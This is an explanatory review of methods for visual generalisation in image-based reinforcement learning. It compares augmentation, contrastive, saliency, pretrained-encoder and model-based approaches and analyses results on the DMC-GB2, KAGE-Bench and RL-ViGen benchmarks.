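Deleting some frequencies from the training images teaches the agent to act without relying on any one band. This should help if a new texture or blur mainly affects some bands and the others contain enough information for control. It does little to prepare the agent for a moved camera, because shifting an image changes where the peaks of each wave fall but leaves the wave's strength almost unchanged, whereas deletion removes the wave.

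### Why the actor needs rotated images too

In SVEA, the actor never trains on strongly altered images. It has to benefit indirectly, through the encoder that it shares with the critic. If training makes

φ(aug(o)) = φ(o)

then π(φ(aug(o))) = π(φ(o)), and the actor behaves identically on both images. Almuzairee and colleagues show where this reasoning fails and propose SADA as a remedy.

A convolutional encoder can learn to ignore many changes of colour. Each of its filters computes a weighted sum of the colour values in a small patch, so a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour gives zero on any uniform background, whether black or purple. Its output at the outline of the body still varies, because the contrast there depends on the colours of both the body and the background, but later layers can correct for some of that variation.

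Moving or rotating the picture has a different effect. After a shift, the same filters respond in other places, and after a rotation, an edge may activate a different filter, so the vector that reaches the actor changes. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would ignore these alterations, but the critic could not learn anything from it. The claim by Almuzairee and colleagues that an encoder cannot learn to ignore them is therefore too strong if taken literally. An encoder that preserves the position and angle of a limb will normally react when the whole picture turns.

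Only the critic can learn to cope with the changed vector, because the actor does not train on altered images. Almuzairee and colleagues measured how much trained agents' actions varied between original and altered images. The actions of SVEA agents varied far more under geometric alterations than under photometric ones, although the agents had trained with both.

Colour changes can also cause problems, because SVEA's loss requires the critic's final estimates to agree, but not the encoder's outputs. Suppose the encoder turns the original image into (3, 0) and a recoloured copy into (3, 1). A critic whose estimates don't depend on the second number satisfies the loss perfectly. But the actor has only received 0 as the second number, so its training doesn't limit how it responds to a 1. Song and colleagues describe the same ambiguity, but here it arises between the encoder and the actor.

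SADA trains the actor on both versions of each image:

L_π = −½ [ Q(φ(o), π(φ(o))) + Q(φ(o), π(φ(aug(o)))) ]

In the second term, the actor chooses an action from the altered image, while the critic judges that action from the original. The critic's task is easier this way, so its judgement is more reliable. The critic has its own loss,

L_Q = ½ { [Q(φ(o), a) − y]² + [Q(φ(aug(o)), a) − y]² }

again with y computed from the unaltered next image. Compared with DrQ, SADA changes both updates, but its critic update is essentially the same as SVEA's with equal weights. What separates SADA from SVEA is the actor update. The critic's part still matters, since removing strong augmentation from the critic made SADA much worse on photometric tests while costing it little on geometric ones.

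The designer still has to choose suitable alterations, and the optimality condition is harder to meet for rotations than for colours. Rotating a side view of a walker also rotates the ground, so the agent can infer which way is down. The agent has no such cue when a robot arm must move towards a target on a plain table and is filmed from above with its base out of view. An image rotated by 90° could also be an unrotated image of a different situation, in which the arm should move in another direction. Training on both would teach the actor conflicting actions for the same image.

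### Constraints on what the encoder keeps

The methods so far adjust the encoder through the critic's error. CURL, SGQN and PIE-G give it another source of guidance.

CURL adds a contrastive loss. It crops the same image in two random ways and trains the encoder to recognise that the two crops belong together. Let q be the encoding of one crop, k₊ the encoding of the other, and k₁, …, k_N the encodings of all the candidates in the batch, including k₊. The loss is

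L_CURL = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ_i exp(qᵀWk_i) ]

where W is a matrix that the agent learns and qᵀWk measures similarity. With four candidates, if the similarity is 2 for the right one and 0 for the rest, the loss is −log(7.39/10.39), or about 0.34. If all four look equally similar, it is log 4, or about 1.39. The encoder can lower the loss by keeping whatever distinguishes one image from another and ignoring the effects of cropping.

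A contrastive loss helps if the features that distinguish images, such as the pose of the body, also matter for control. But a drifting cloud distinguishes images too, so the loss encourages the encoder to represent it. If the background is black in every training image, it does not distinguish any of them, so the loss does not directly constrain how the encoder responds to a purple one.

SGQN uses saliency maps during training. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate and builds a mask M that keeps only the most influential ones. One of its losses asks the critic to give the same estimate with the other pixels blacked out:

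L_mask = [Q(o, a) − Q(M ⊙ o, a)]²

In another, a small additional network learns to predict the mask from the encoding of an altered image, which pushes the encoder to retain the locations of the important regions. Park and colleagues describe the aim as making the encoder focus on regions relevant to the action.

A weakness of this method is that the mask comes from the critic itself. If the critic relies on the right pixels, the losses reinforce that reliance. But in the Sonic experiment, the saliency maps highlighted the timer, so a mask made from them would have kept the timer and might have removed the obstacles. Saliency shows which pixels the critic uses, and those can be useful in training for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

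PIE-G takes the encoder out of the agent's training altogether. It uses the early layers of a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and keeps their weights fixed. Only the networks after them learn from reward:

z = φ_ImageNet(o), L_Q = [Q(z, a) − y]²

Early layers tend to respond to edges, corners and textures, and they preserve a rough map of where these occur. Later layers respond more to categories such as dog breeds, which are of little use for controlling movement. The layers were trained on photographs with many colours and backgrounds, a variety that a single simulated scene does not provide.

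Freezing the encoder prevents it from overfitting to the training scene, but the actor and the critic can still overfit. They have been trained only on features from that scene, and a purple background may produce different ones. PIE-G therefore depends on edges and textures staying recognisable under new conditions, which makes the camouflaged Unitree robots in RL-ViGen a hard case for it.

### Generalising without altered images

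Batra and Sukhatme propose ALDA, which trains on the original images alone. It is meant to learn a disentangled code, in which each number represents one property of the scene, such as the angle of a hip joint. If a new colour changes only the number for colour, the agent can correct that number and leave the others unchanged.

The encoder outputs 12 numbers for each frame. Every number has its own codebook, a short list of values v_j1, v_j2 and so on that it may take, and ALDA replaces the encoder's output with a weighted average of those values:

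z_j = Σ_k w_jk v_jk, with w_jk = exp(−β|φ(o)_j − v_jk|) / Σ_l exp(−β|φ(o)_j − v_jl|)

When β is large, nearly all the weight falls on the closest value. With an invented codebook of −1, 0 and 1 and β = 10, an output of 0.8 becomes about 0.998. An output of 3, far beyond anything in training, becomes almost exactly 1. Batra and Sukhatme compare this to associative memory, in which a distorted input brings back the nearest stored pattern. A decoder must then rebuild the frame from the corrected numbers. The loss is

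L_ALDA = ‖φ(o) − sg(z)‖² + reconstruction error + 0.1 × (sum of squared encoder and decoder weights)

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats z as a fixed target. A further network combines the codes of successive frames so that the agent can infer speeds.

The correction depends on how well the numbers separate the properties. If purple shifts the number for a hip angle from 0 to 0.8, the codebook will turn it into a value for the wrong angle. Batra and Sukhatme acknowledge that many different decompositions fit the same images, so a correct separation is never guaranteed. Without a numerical measure of disentanglement for these tasks, they varied one number at a time and inspected the decoder's images. Many of the numbers appeared to control one aspect of the body. The images that showed separate numbers for colour came from an agent trained on random colours. An agent that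 has seen only one colour scheme has no examples from which to learn that colour is a separate property.

They also argue that data augmentation leads to a weaker form of the same thing. They claim that if the critic's estimates do not depend on irrelevant properties, no number in the code can mix relevant and irrelevant properties. An exception is a code that contains the numbers s + e and e, where s is relevant and e is not. A critic that subtracts the second number from the first recovers s and is unaffected by e, although the first number mixes the two. As in SVEA, the critic can supply an invariance that the code lacks.

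### When the agent plans with its own predictions

Model-based agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions. TD-MPC2, the algorithm on which Park and colleagues built VIGOR, encodes the current image as z_t and uses a dynamics network d to predict the codes that would follow a series of actions:

ẑ_{t+1} = d(z_t, a_t), ẑ_{t+2} = d(ẑ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), and so on

It compares several such series by their predicted rewards and carries out the start of the best one.

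A visual change moves z_t away from the codes that occurred in training, so d has to work from an unfamiliar input. The resulting error can then grow, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step multiplied the error by 1.5, it would be 3.4 times as large after three steps and 58 times as large after ten. If every step multiplied it by 0.8, it would shrink. Whether it grows depends on what the dynamics network has learned. The agent restarts its predictions from the next real image, but that image contains the same visual change. An agent without a model avoids these repeated predictions because it passes each image through its encoder and actor only once.

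TD-MPC2 normally trains its dynamics network with the loss

L_dyn = ‖d(φ(o_t), a_t) − sg(φ(o_{t+1}))‖²

which compares the predicted code with the code of the image that actually came next. VIGOR alters this training in three ways and leaves the planning procedure as it was.

VIGOR randomly splits each training batch in half. Images in one half receive a weak alteration τ_w, which is a small random shift. The other half receive the same kind of shift, followed by a strong alteration τ_s, which is a random overlay. The encoder processes both halves together, so only half the images in each batch are strongly altered.

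**Dynamics consistency.** The agent encodes the first image of each recorded sequence, weakly or strongly altered according to its half of the batch, and predicts several steps ahead using the actions that it really took. At each step h, the prediction must match the code of the real image, with only a weak alteration:

L_DC = ‖ẑ_{t+h} − sg(φ(τ_w(o_{t+h})))‖²

This loss replaces L_dyn. A strong alteration enters only at the start of the sequence, and the dynamics network learns to bring the predictions back to where they would have been without it. In terms of the example above, the loss pushes the growth factor for this kind of error below 1.

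**Encoder stabilisation.** Training on mixed inputs can distort the encoder, which also serves the critic, the reward predictor and the planner. VIGOR therefore compares the codes of two versions of the same image, z_w after a weak alteration and z_ws after a strong one as well:

L_ES = ‖ z_ws/‖z_ws‖ − sg(z_w/‖z_w‖) ‖²

Dividing each code by its length leaves only its direction. The loss equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the codes, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. Because of the stop-gradient, training moves the code of the strongly altered version towards that of the weakly altered one, not the reverse. Park and colleagues took this loss from SODA, the method for which Hansen and Wang built DMC-GB.

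VIGOR adds L_ES to TD-MPC2's remaining losses, which are for predicted rewards and action values. Dr. G, an earlier model-based method, also works on both the encoder and the predictions, but unlike VIGOR it needs contrastive losses and a network that infers which action led from one code to the next.

VIGOR still depends on the choice of alterations, even though its losses act on codes rather than images. Park and colleagues argue that consistency between codes drives its robustness, whichever strong alteration they use, but the three they tried (random overlay, random convolution and SRM) all mainly change appearance and leave objects in place. They acknowledge that VIGOR does not address geometric distortions and that unseen camera rotations remain difficult for it.

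The table lists the assumption behind each method. The last column gives likely weaknesses, mostly inferred from how the methods work rather than measured.

| Method | Main assumption | Change likely to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, DrQ-v2 | Moving the picture by up to four pixels does not alter the value of an action, and larger changes will not occur | New colours, new backgrounds, a large camera movement |
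| SVEA | Test images resemble the altered training images, and the encoder removes the difference before it reaches the actor | Rotation or a large shift of the picture |
| SRM | The agent can act well on whichever frequencies a change leaves intact | A moved camera |
| SADA | The designer has included the right alterations, and each preserves the value of every action | A camera that moves to the side and reveals hidden parts of the scene |
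| CURL | Whatever distinguishes one image from another also matters for control | A moving video background |
| SGQN | The pixels that most affect the critic belong to the task | A new look for a cue that happened to predict reward in training, such as a timer |
| PIE-G | Edges and textures learned from photographs stay recognisable | A robot in the same colour as its surroundings |
| ALDA | Each number in the code describes one property, and a new image disturbs few of them | A shaking camera combined with a video background |
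| VIGOR | The strong alterations in training resemble the change in the test | Camera rotation |

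## What tests limited to one kind of visual change show and miss

SVEA, which Hansen and colleagues published in 2021, performed well on the recoloured scenes and video backgrounds that most papers used as tests. In 2024, Almuzairee and colleagues found that it largely failed when they rotated or shifted the image. They argue that nobody had noticed because existing benchmarks mostly tested photometric changes. The Distracting Control Suite has included camera movement, a geometric change, from the start, but the widely used DMC-GB had no geometric tests.

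### The two halves of DMC-GB2

To measure the difference, Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on six DeepMind Control tasks: a walker that stands, a walker that walks, a running cheetah, a finger that spins an object, a cart that swings up a pole, and a cup that catches a ball. Each agent trained for a million steps, then ran 100 episodes in each of the 12 test sets, six geometric and six photometric. They used five random seeds per task and the same settings for every task.

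They compared four methods. DrQ trained with small shifts only. "Naive augmentation" is DrQ with strong alterations applied to every image, including those used to compute the critic's target. SVEA and SADA apply the same alterations more selectively. In the main experiment, the last three methods trained with three photometric and three geometric alterations. In a second, they trained only with the kind of alteration that the test would contain.

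The table gives mean returns out of a possible 1,000. The last two columns are averages of the published scores for each task and test set.

| Method | Trained on both kinds, geometric tests | Trained on both kinds, photometric tests | Trained on geometric only, geometric tests | Trained on photometric only, photometric tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (small shifts only) | 184 | 322 | 184 | 322 |
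| Naive augmentation | 217 | 246 | 456 | 642 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 | 331 | 668 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 | 705 | 752 |

In the main experiment, SVEA reached 80% of SADA's score on the photometric tests. Those tests alone would have made SADA look like a solid improvement on a method that already worked. On the geometric tests, SVEA reached only a third of SADA's score and was 48 points ahead of DrQ, which had never trained on strongly altered images. SVEA had trained on the same rotated and shifted images as SADA, so a lack of exposure to them does not explain its low score. The result fits the argument that the actor has to train on such images too.

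SADA trained on rotations and shifts, so its score of 690 is little evidence of how well it would handle a geometric change it didn't train on, such as a camera that moves to the side.

SADA came first on both the geometric and the photometric tests, so either half alone would have identified it as the best method, but the ranking of other methods can depend on which half is used. A variant of SADA that keeps strong alterations out of the critic's training scored 655 on the geometric tests, 423 points above SVEA, and 432 on the photometric tests, 95 points below it. The variant's overall average was higher, at 543 against 380, but that average gives the two halves equal weight. An engineer whose camera is fixed would have reason to give the geometric tests less weight.

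In another reversal, in the second experiment, SVEA narrowly beat naive augmentation on the photometric tests but lost to it by 125 points on the geometric ones. The photometric lead is too small to trust. On the standing walker task, SVEA averaged about 815 in the easier photometric tests, with a standard deviation of about 340 across the five seeds, which is roughly what four good runs and one failed run would produce. Naive augmentation has a similar spread on the ball-catching task. One more failed run with either method could decide which one leads.

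Adding geometric alterations to the training images also lowered scores on the same photometric tests. Naive augmentation fell from 642 to 246, while SVEA lost 141 points and SADA lost 94. A study that used only photometric changes in training and testing could therefore make SVEA's more selective method appear to offer little benefit.

Results also varied between tasks within each half. In the hard shift test, DrQ scored 676 on the ball-catching task and 3 on the spinning task. In the easy colour test, DrQ beat SADA by 341 to 252 on the cheetah-running task, although SADA had the higher average overall.

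Some later papers still report only photometric results from these suites. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested on hard colours and both levels of video background from DMC-GB. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports results on hard videos and hard colours from the same suite. Its method scored highest on both walker tasks in the hard video test but scored 490 on the spinning task, where an earlier method scored 910. *From Observations to Events* (2026) used the newer DMC-GB2, which has geometric tests, but lists only the six photometric sets as test environments. It concludes that its method generalises robustly on DMC-GB2, but its evidence supports this only for the photometric half of the suite.

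### One property at a time

A photometric score still averages over several kinds of change. With KAGE-Bench, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Cherepanov and colleagues tried to trace each failure to a single visual cause. Their platform game has 93 adjustable settings, 128 background pictures and 27 animated figures. It can run at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but at only about 52,000 when a network is being trained on it.

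After trial runs with PPO, they chose 34 pairs of training and test conditions in six categories. Both conditions in a pair have the same physics and rewards. They trained ten agents on each pair, for 25 million steps each, and tested them at regular intervals for 128 episodes in each condition. The scores are averages of the best values that each run reached, as in the example with the purple background. The 340 runs took about 500 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

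In the table, a loss is a share of the training score, except for return, where it is the difference in points.

| Category | Pairs | Success rate in training | Success rate in test | Loss of success | Loss of distance | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% | 448 |
| Effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% | 501 |
| Layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% | 161 |
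| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% | 818 |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% | 129 |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 116 |

"Filters" alter the whole picture, for example by changing its brightness, shifting its hues or adding noise. The three "effects" are all lights added to the scene. A change of "layout" turns the ground from cyan to red but keeps its shape. In RL-ViGen, by contrast, a new layout means a new road.

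Cherepanov and colleagues say that each pair changes exactly one parameter, but one of the pairs for agent appearance turns a teal circle into a pink line, which changes both shape and colour. Success fell by 31% in that pair, compared with 14% in a neighbouring pair that changed only the colour and 30% in another that changed only the shape. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the shape, although each figure comes from a separate set of ten agents, and some of those agents had not learned the game well.

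Results can differ more within a category than between categories. Among the filters, coarser pixels reduced success by 34%, while reversing the hues reduced it by 99%. Among the distractors, 27 kinds of figures standing at fixed places in the landscape did not reduce success, while seven moving shapes that looked exactly like the agent reduced it by 92%.

Distractors that looked like the agent caused failure only when they were always in view. When the agent was a skeleton, other skeletons in the landscape lowered its performance by 1%, while skeletons that followed the camera lowered it by 31%. The network probably fails to distinguish the agent from a lookalike that is constantly on screen. A test would have missed this if its distractors only passed through view or looked nothing like the agent.

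### Why the background average describes neither group

Success falls by an average of 53.3% across the ten background pairs, but the drop in any single pair is not close to that average. In the three pairs marked with an asterisk, the agent is a skeleton instead of a simple shape.

| Training background | Test background | Success rate in training | Success rate in test | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
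| Black | Noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime, indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | 128 pictures | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3% |
| Black* | Purple | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| Red, green, blue | Purple, lime, indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| One picture | Another picture | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| One picture* | Another picture | 0.97 | 0.89 | 8.3% |
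| Three pictures | Another picture | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |
| Three pictures* | Another picture | 0.97 | 0.98 | −1.0% |

The five sets of agents that trained on a black background lost between 92% and 99% of their success, with an average loss of 96%. The other five lost 7% on average and at most 19%, and two of them did slightly better in the test than in training. Background ranks in the middle of the table because its average combines these two groups equally. If Cherepanov and colleagues had included only the pairs with black training backgrounds, it would have been the most damaging of the six categories, and with only the other pairs it would have been the least damaging.

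Most of these pairs differ in their test backgrounds as well as their training backgrounds, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of training. But two pairs share a test with purple, lime or indigo backgrounds, none of which appeared in either group's training. Agents trained on black succeeded in 1% of episodes, and agents trained on red, green and blue succeeded in 65%. For this test at least, the difference came from the training images.

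Training with a single background picture was enough to prepare agents for another. Even one picture provides variety, because it contains many colours and shapes and, with the game's default settings, slides past as the agent moves. The network therefore sees the figure and the ground against changing surroundings, which a plain black background does not provide. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test agents trained on pictures against plain purple or noise, so the pictures may have prepared them only for other pictures.

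Averages can also mislead when a test set includes the training condition. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on a black background, then tested them on black alone and on larger sets that added white, red, green and blue one at a time. Success fell as the set grew. Each background had an equal share of the episodes, so an agent that always succeeded on black and never on anything else would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. The shrinking share of familiar episodes can produce a falling curve like this, so the curve doesn't show that a varied test is harder than a uniform one.

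### Distance, return and success

One measure of failure is not enough, because distance alone would have made both the filters and the colour ground change seem mild. Under filters, the average distance fell by only 11.7%, from 431 units to 381, while the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11. With the colour ground change, distance fell by 4% and success by 63%.

The large drops in success rate are partly due to the high threshold for success. An episode lasts 500 steps, a perfect run covers about 500 units, and success requires 490, so an agent that loses a few seconds at one obstacle fails, as does one that never leaves the start. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed all colour from the picture, average distance fell from 499 to 436 units and the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Performance therefore appears to collapse when measured by success rate but to slow only modestly when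 measured by distance. The researchers say that they did not choose the threshold to exaggerate the gaps, but a threshold of 400 units would probably have produced a much smaller drop in success.

Return has a different weakness. The reward at each step is

r = 0.2 × (new ground covered) − 10 × [jump] − 0.1 − 5 × [no horizontal movement]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the agent did what it describes and 0 otherwise. A perfect run earns about 100 points for distance and loses 50 for time, and every step with the jump button pressed costs another 10. The penalties for jumping can therefore outweigh everything else.

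The blind right-and-jump policy succeeds 59% of the time, but it loses 500 × 10 = 5,000 points for jumping and ends with a return of about −5,000. A policy that presses buttons at random never completes the course, yet its return is higher, at about −3,892. Neither policy uses the image, so a high success rate does not prove that an agent can navigate the game by sight.

Return can also make very different failures look alike. When agents trained on one background picture were tested on another, their return fell by 170 points, but they still succeeded in 85% of episodes. Adding strong random noise to the picture lowered return by 210 points and success from 90% to 13%. The falls in return alone would not show that the agents had nearly stopped finishing the course in the second case.

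Which category of visual change looks worst depends on the measure. Filters reduce success the most, while backgrounds cause the largest drops in distance and return. Cherepanov and colleagues warn in a summary for lay readers that the usual measures can hide real failures, and in the paper they recommend reporting return, success and distance together. This advice suits a platform game with a finishing line. Running tasks in DeepMind Control have no finishing line, so reporting a success rate would require choosing a threshold. Their rewards also measure how well the body is doing at each step, which makes return a more natural summary there than in the platform game.

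A small gap can also mean that an agent never learned the task. The success rate of 0.90 on a black background has a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The failed run's success rate cannot fall further when the background changes, so it pulls the average gap towards zero. In one filter test, which changed the colours at random at every step, the average distance rose from 407 units to 421 while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. Perhaps the flicker got a few agents moving that had been stuck in training.

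### Remedies on the eight hardest pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested several remedies on eight of the hardest pairs. One combined PPO with colour cutout, which covers a random rectangle of each training image with a random colour. This followed RAD, a method that trains existing algorithms on altered images. The agents reached a success rate of 1.00 in training on all eight pairs, so the alteration made learning more reliable. In the tests, they did better than plain PPO on seven pairs.

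| Change in the test | Success rate in test, plain PPO | Success rate in test, PPO with colour cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the agent | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four added lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Maximum brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Light spreading from the centre | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Reversed hues | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In the other two pairs, the background changed from black to noise and from black to purple. Colour cutout raised the return from −1,979 to −304 with noise and from −1,489 to −261 with purple.

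Improvement on seven of the eight pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because plain PPO succeeded in at most 6% of episodes on those seven, which left almost no room for a remedy to do worse. The red ground was the only test in which plain PPO succeeded often enough for a large drop to be possible, and colour cutout eliminated nearly all of that success. The return also fell, from −280 to −605.

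Cherepanov and colleagues do not explain this exception. A plausible reason is that colour cutout teaches the agent to ignore patches of unexpected colour, and a red floor is a large patch that the agent needs to notice. If so, this would help the agent cope with lights and stray shapes but hurt its performance when the ground changes. Kirk and colleagues predicted trade-offs of this kind on theoretical grounds. Without the layout pair, the comparison would have shown only improvements.

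The other remedies could not be ranked because their agents failed to learn the game. CURL, DrQ, SVEA and PPO with random crops (enlarged back to full size) all had success rates of about 1% even under training conditions. Generalisation cannot be measured in an agent that has not learned the task, so these runs do not show that SVEA generalises badly.

Cherepanov and colleagues blame the geometric alterations. The agent has to judge its distance from a hole and jump at the right moment, which they argue depends on exact positions on the screen. Some crops also remove the agent from the image. As evidence, they note that colour cutout, which leaves everything in place, worked as expected.

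This explanation is convincing for the crops, because both versions used PPO and differed only in the alteration. An enlarged crop also stretches the apparent distance between the figure and the hole. The explanation is less convincing for DrQ, whose shifts move the figure and the hole together and leave the distance between them unchanged. Unlike PPO, DrQ, SVEA and CURL also learn from a replay buffer, which could have prevented learning instead. Running DrQ without its shifts would help separate the explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

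Until someone does this, the failure of SVEA in the platform game is weak evidence that rankings change between task families. It does show that a default setting that is harmless in one family may cause failure in another. Small random shifts helped agents learn in DeepMind Control, so a researcher who had worked only there would have had no reason to question them.

Cherepanov and colleagues ask readers not to treat the order of the six categories as universal, for several reasons. They chose the pairs with one PPO network, and they say that a stronger or differently built agent might find other changes difficult. They also kept some easy pairs on purpose, so each category average depends on their selection. The layout category has only one pair, so it has no meaningful average. The changes are stylised rather than realistic, and the game has one set of physics and one goal.

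None of the 34 pairs in KAGE-Bench rotates or shifts the picture or moves the camera, and the researchers leave geometric changes to future work. An agent could therefore pass every test and still have the weakness that Almuzairee and colleagues found in SVEA.

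## The RL-ViGen comparison of algorithms across five task families

KAGE-Bench carefully separates the kinds of visual change, but it contains only one game. An algorithm that copes with a purple background in that game might still fail at driving a car or controlling a robot hand. Yuan and colleagues built RL-ViGen, presented at NeurIPS 2023, to compare algorithms across tasks as different as these. The algorithms they tested date from 2020 to 2022.

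### The argument against narrow benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues objected to the benchmarks used in most papers on visual generalisation. Procgen has varied levels, but its images are unrealistic and the agent has only a few discrete actions. DMC-GB and the Distracting Control Suite require continuous control, but Yuan and colleagues describe the tasks in both as solely locomotion, a slight exaggeration since DMC-GB includes spinning an object and the Distracting Control Suite includes reaching for a target. Some researchers treated DMC-GB as a gold standard, and papers usually promoted new algorithms by showing that they beat earlier ones on such tests. Yuan and colleagues argue that this encourages methods that fit the benchmarks rather than real problems and gives a distorted view of progress.

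The argument makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that narrow tests leave out conditions in which leading algorithms fail, which wider testing can show directly. The second is that researchers who kept whatever raised their DMC-GB scores ended up with methods that suit DMC-GB in particular. To support the second claim, one would want to rank the algorithms on both DMC-GB and other tasks, using the same code. Yuan and colleagues did not publish a ranking of all their algorithms on the original DMC-GB tasks, so their results mainly support the first claim.

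### Eight algorithms and ten tasks

RL-ViGen implements eight algorithms in one codebase. DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL are designed mainly to learn quickly, while SVEA, SRM, PIE-G and SGQN are designed to be robust to visual change. The eighth, VRL3, was the leading algorithm for the Adroit hand tasks. Shared code matters because the original versions were built on different base algorithms. SVEA and SRM, for example, used soft actor-critic, whereas PIE-G used DDPG, so a difference between their published scores could have come from the base algorithm.

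Yuan and colleagues trained each agent in one fixed scene and tested it zero-shot. They used five random seeds per task and reported means with 95% confidence intervals. The five families contain ten tasks.

| Family | Tasks | Changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (DeepMind Control) | A four-legged Unitree robot stands or walks | Colours and light |
| Driving (CARLA) | Driving on a highway | Weather and light; in a separate test, new road layouts |
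| Navigation (Habitat) | Finding a place shown in a picture | Appearance and light |
| Arm manipulation (Robosuite) | Opening a door, lifting an object, fitting a peg into a hole with two arms | Background, light, arm colour and video; in a separate test, new arms |
| Hand manipulation (Adroit) | Using a door, a hammer or a pen | Colours, video and light; in a separate test, camera view |

DrQ and DrQ-v2 could barely learn the hand tasks, so for that family Yuan and colleagues rebuilt the other methods on top of VRL3, which has a safeguard against runaway value estimates. In the hand tests, "PIE-G" therefore means PIE-G's encoder combined with VRL3's learning procedure. Yuan and colleagues used only the last of VRL3's three stages, in which it learns by trial and error. They left out the first two, which are training on ImageNet photographs and then learning from expert demonstrations.

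The hand tests include six algorithms, and each of the other four families has seven. Only CURL, SVEA, SRM, PIE-G and SGQN appear in all five. The researchers changed CURL from its published form, using one encoder instead of two because this made it learn about as fast as DrQ-v2.

The researchers also simplified the navigation task to 500 starting positions and a single destination, so an agent can learn the way to one place without having to interpret a new goal picture each time. The test measures whether the agent still recognises its surroundings when their appearance changes.

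### What happened in each family

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), compiles the scores for every family except navigation. They estimated each algorithm's training score from the published learning curves, so the training figures below are approximate. The table gives scores at the hardest level of each test. The first three score columns are returns, on scales that differ between families, and the last two are success rates.

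| Algorithm | Locomotion | Driving, weather and light | Robot arms, appearance | Robot hand, colours | Robot hand, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 131 | 6 | 142 | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 224 | 22 | 142 | 60% | 16% |
| SRM | 201 | 45 | 64 | 37% | 13% |
| SVEA | 202 | 22 | 75 | 23% | 10% |
| DrQ-v2 | 89 | 3 | 45 | – | – |
| DrQ | 53 | 23 | 50 | – | – |
| CURL | 80 | 1 | 55 | 1% | 23% |
| VRL3 | – | – | – | 0% | 22% |

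Yuan and colleagues judge the four robust methods comparable in locomotion. At the easier level, SVEA scored 343, SGQN 332, SRM 326 and PIE-G 260, with CURL just behind at 253. At the harder level, where the robot's colour resembles its surroundings, PIE-G came first and SGQN fell well behind the other three. CURL and DrQ-v2 had the highest training scores, at about 830 each, but scored below 100 at the harder level. They conclude from such cases that better training performance does not guarantee better generalisation.

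A researcher who tested only these two tasks would have missed most of the differences between the algorithms. At the easier level, CURL and PIE-G would have seemed almost equally good. But when only the background behind a robot arm changed, the four robust methods scored between 242 and 305, and the other three between 48 and 59.

In the driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues call SRM the best method under changed weather and lighting. The individual scores support this only at the hardest level, which has two low-light conditions.

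| Algorithm | Training (approximate) | Easy | Medium | Hard | New road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 49 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 |
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 |
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3 |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 38 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 |
| CURL | 87 | 34 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

SVEA was slightly ahead of SRM at the easy and medium levels, but the two-point difference at medium is too small to interpret with five seeds. SRM averages 66 over the three levels and SVEA about 62, so SRM's overall lead depends on driving in poor light.

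On the robot-arm tasks, PIE-G scored highest with a new background (305) and when the researchers added a moving light and recoloured the arm (175). When they also added a video background, PIE-G and SGQN tied at 142, while SRM dropped from 156 to 64 and SVEA from 144 to 75. Park and colleagues later reused these three levels as "eval-easy", "eval-hard" and "eval-extreme", so their "hard" level has no video background, unlike the level that Wibowo and colleagues call "hard".

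On the robot hand tasks, PIE-G and SGQN both scored between 62% and 66% at the easier levels for colours and video. At the harder levels, PIE-G scored 60% with new colours and 56% with video, while SGQN fell to 32% in each. VRL3 and CURL succeeded in about 90% and 86% of training episodes, respectively, but almost never succeeded with new colours or video.

The algorithms' ranking changed when the camera moved. With a small change of view, SGQN scored 73% and PIE-G 71%. With a large change, SGQN still scored 51%, but PIE-G dropped to 16%, below VRL3 and CURL. These results all come from the same hand tasks, so a change of task family cannot explain the new ranking. This is consistent with Almuzairee and colleagues' later finding in DMC-GB2 that a high photometric score did not imply a high geometric one.

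On the only navigation task in the comparison, PIE-G had the highest success rate in the redecorated buildings, measured over ten attempts in each of ten scenes, and SGQN did badly.

No algorithm did well on unfamiliar road layouts. DrQ scored highest, at 16, but it had reached only about 38 in training. On unfamiliar robot arms, the robust methods scored between 98 and 103 and the other three between 76 and 91. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a slight advantage for methods trained on more varied information.

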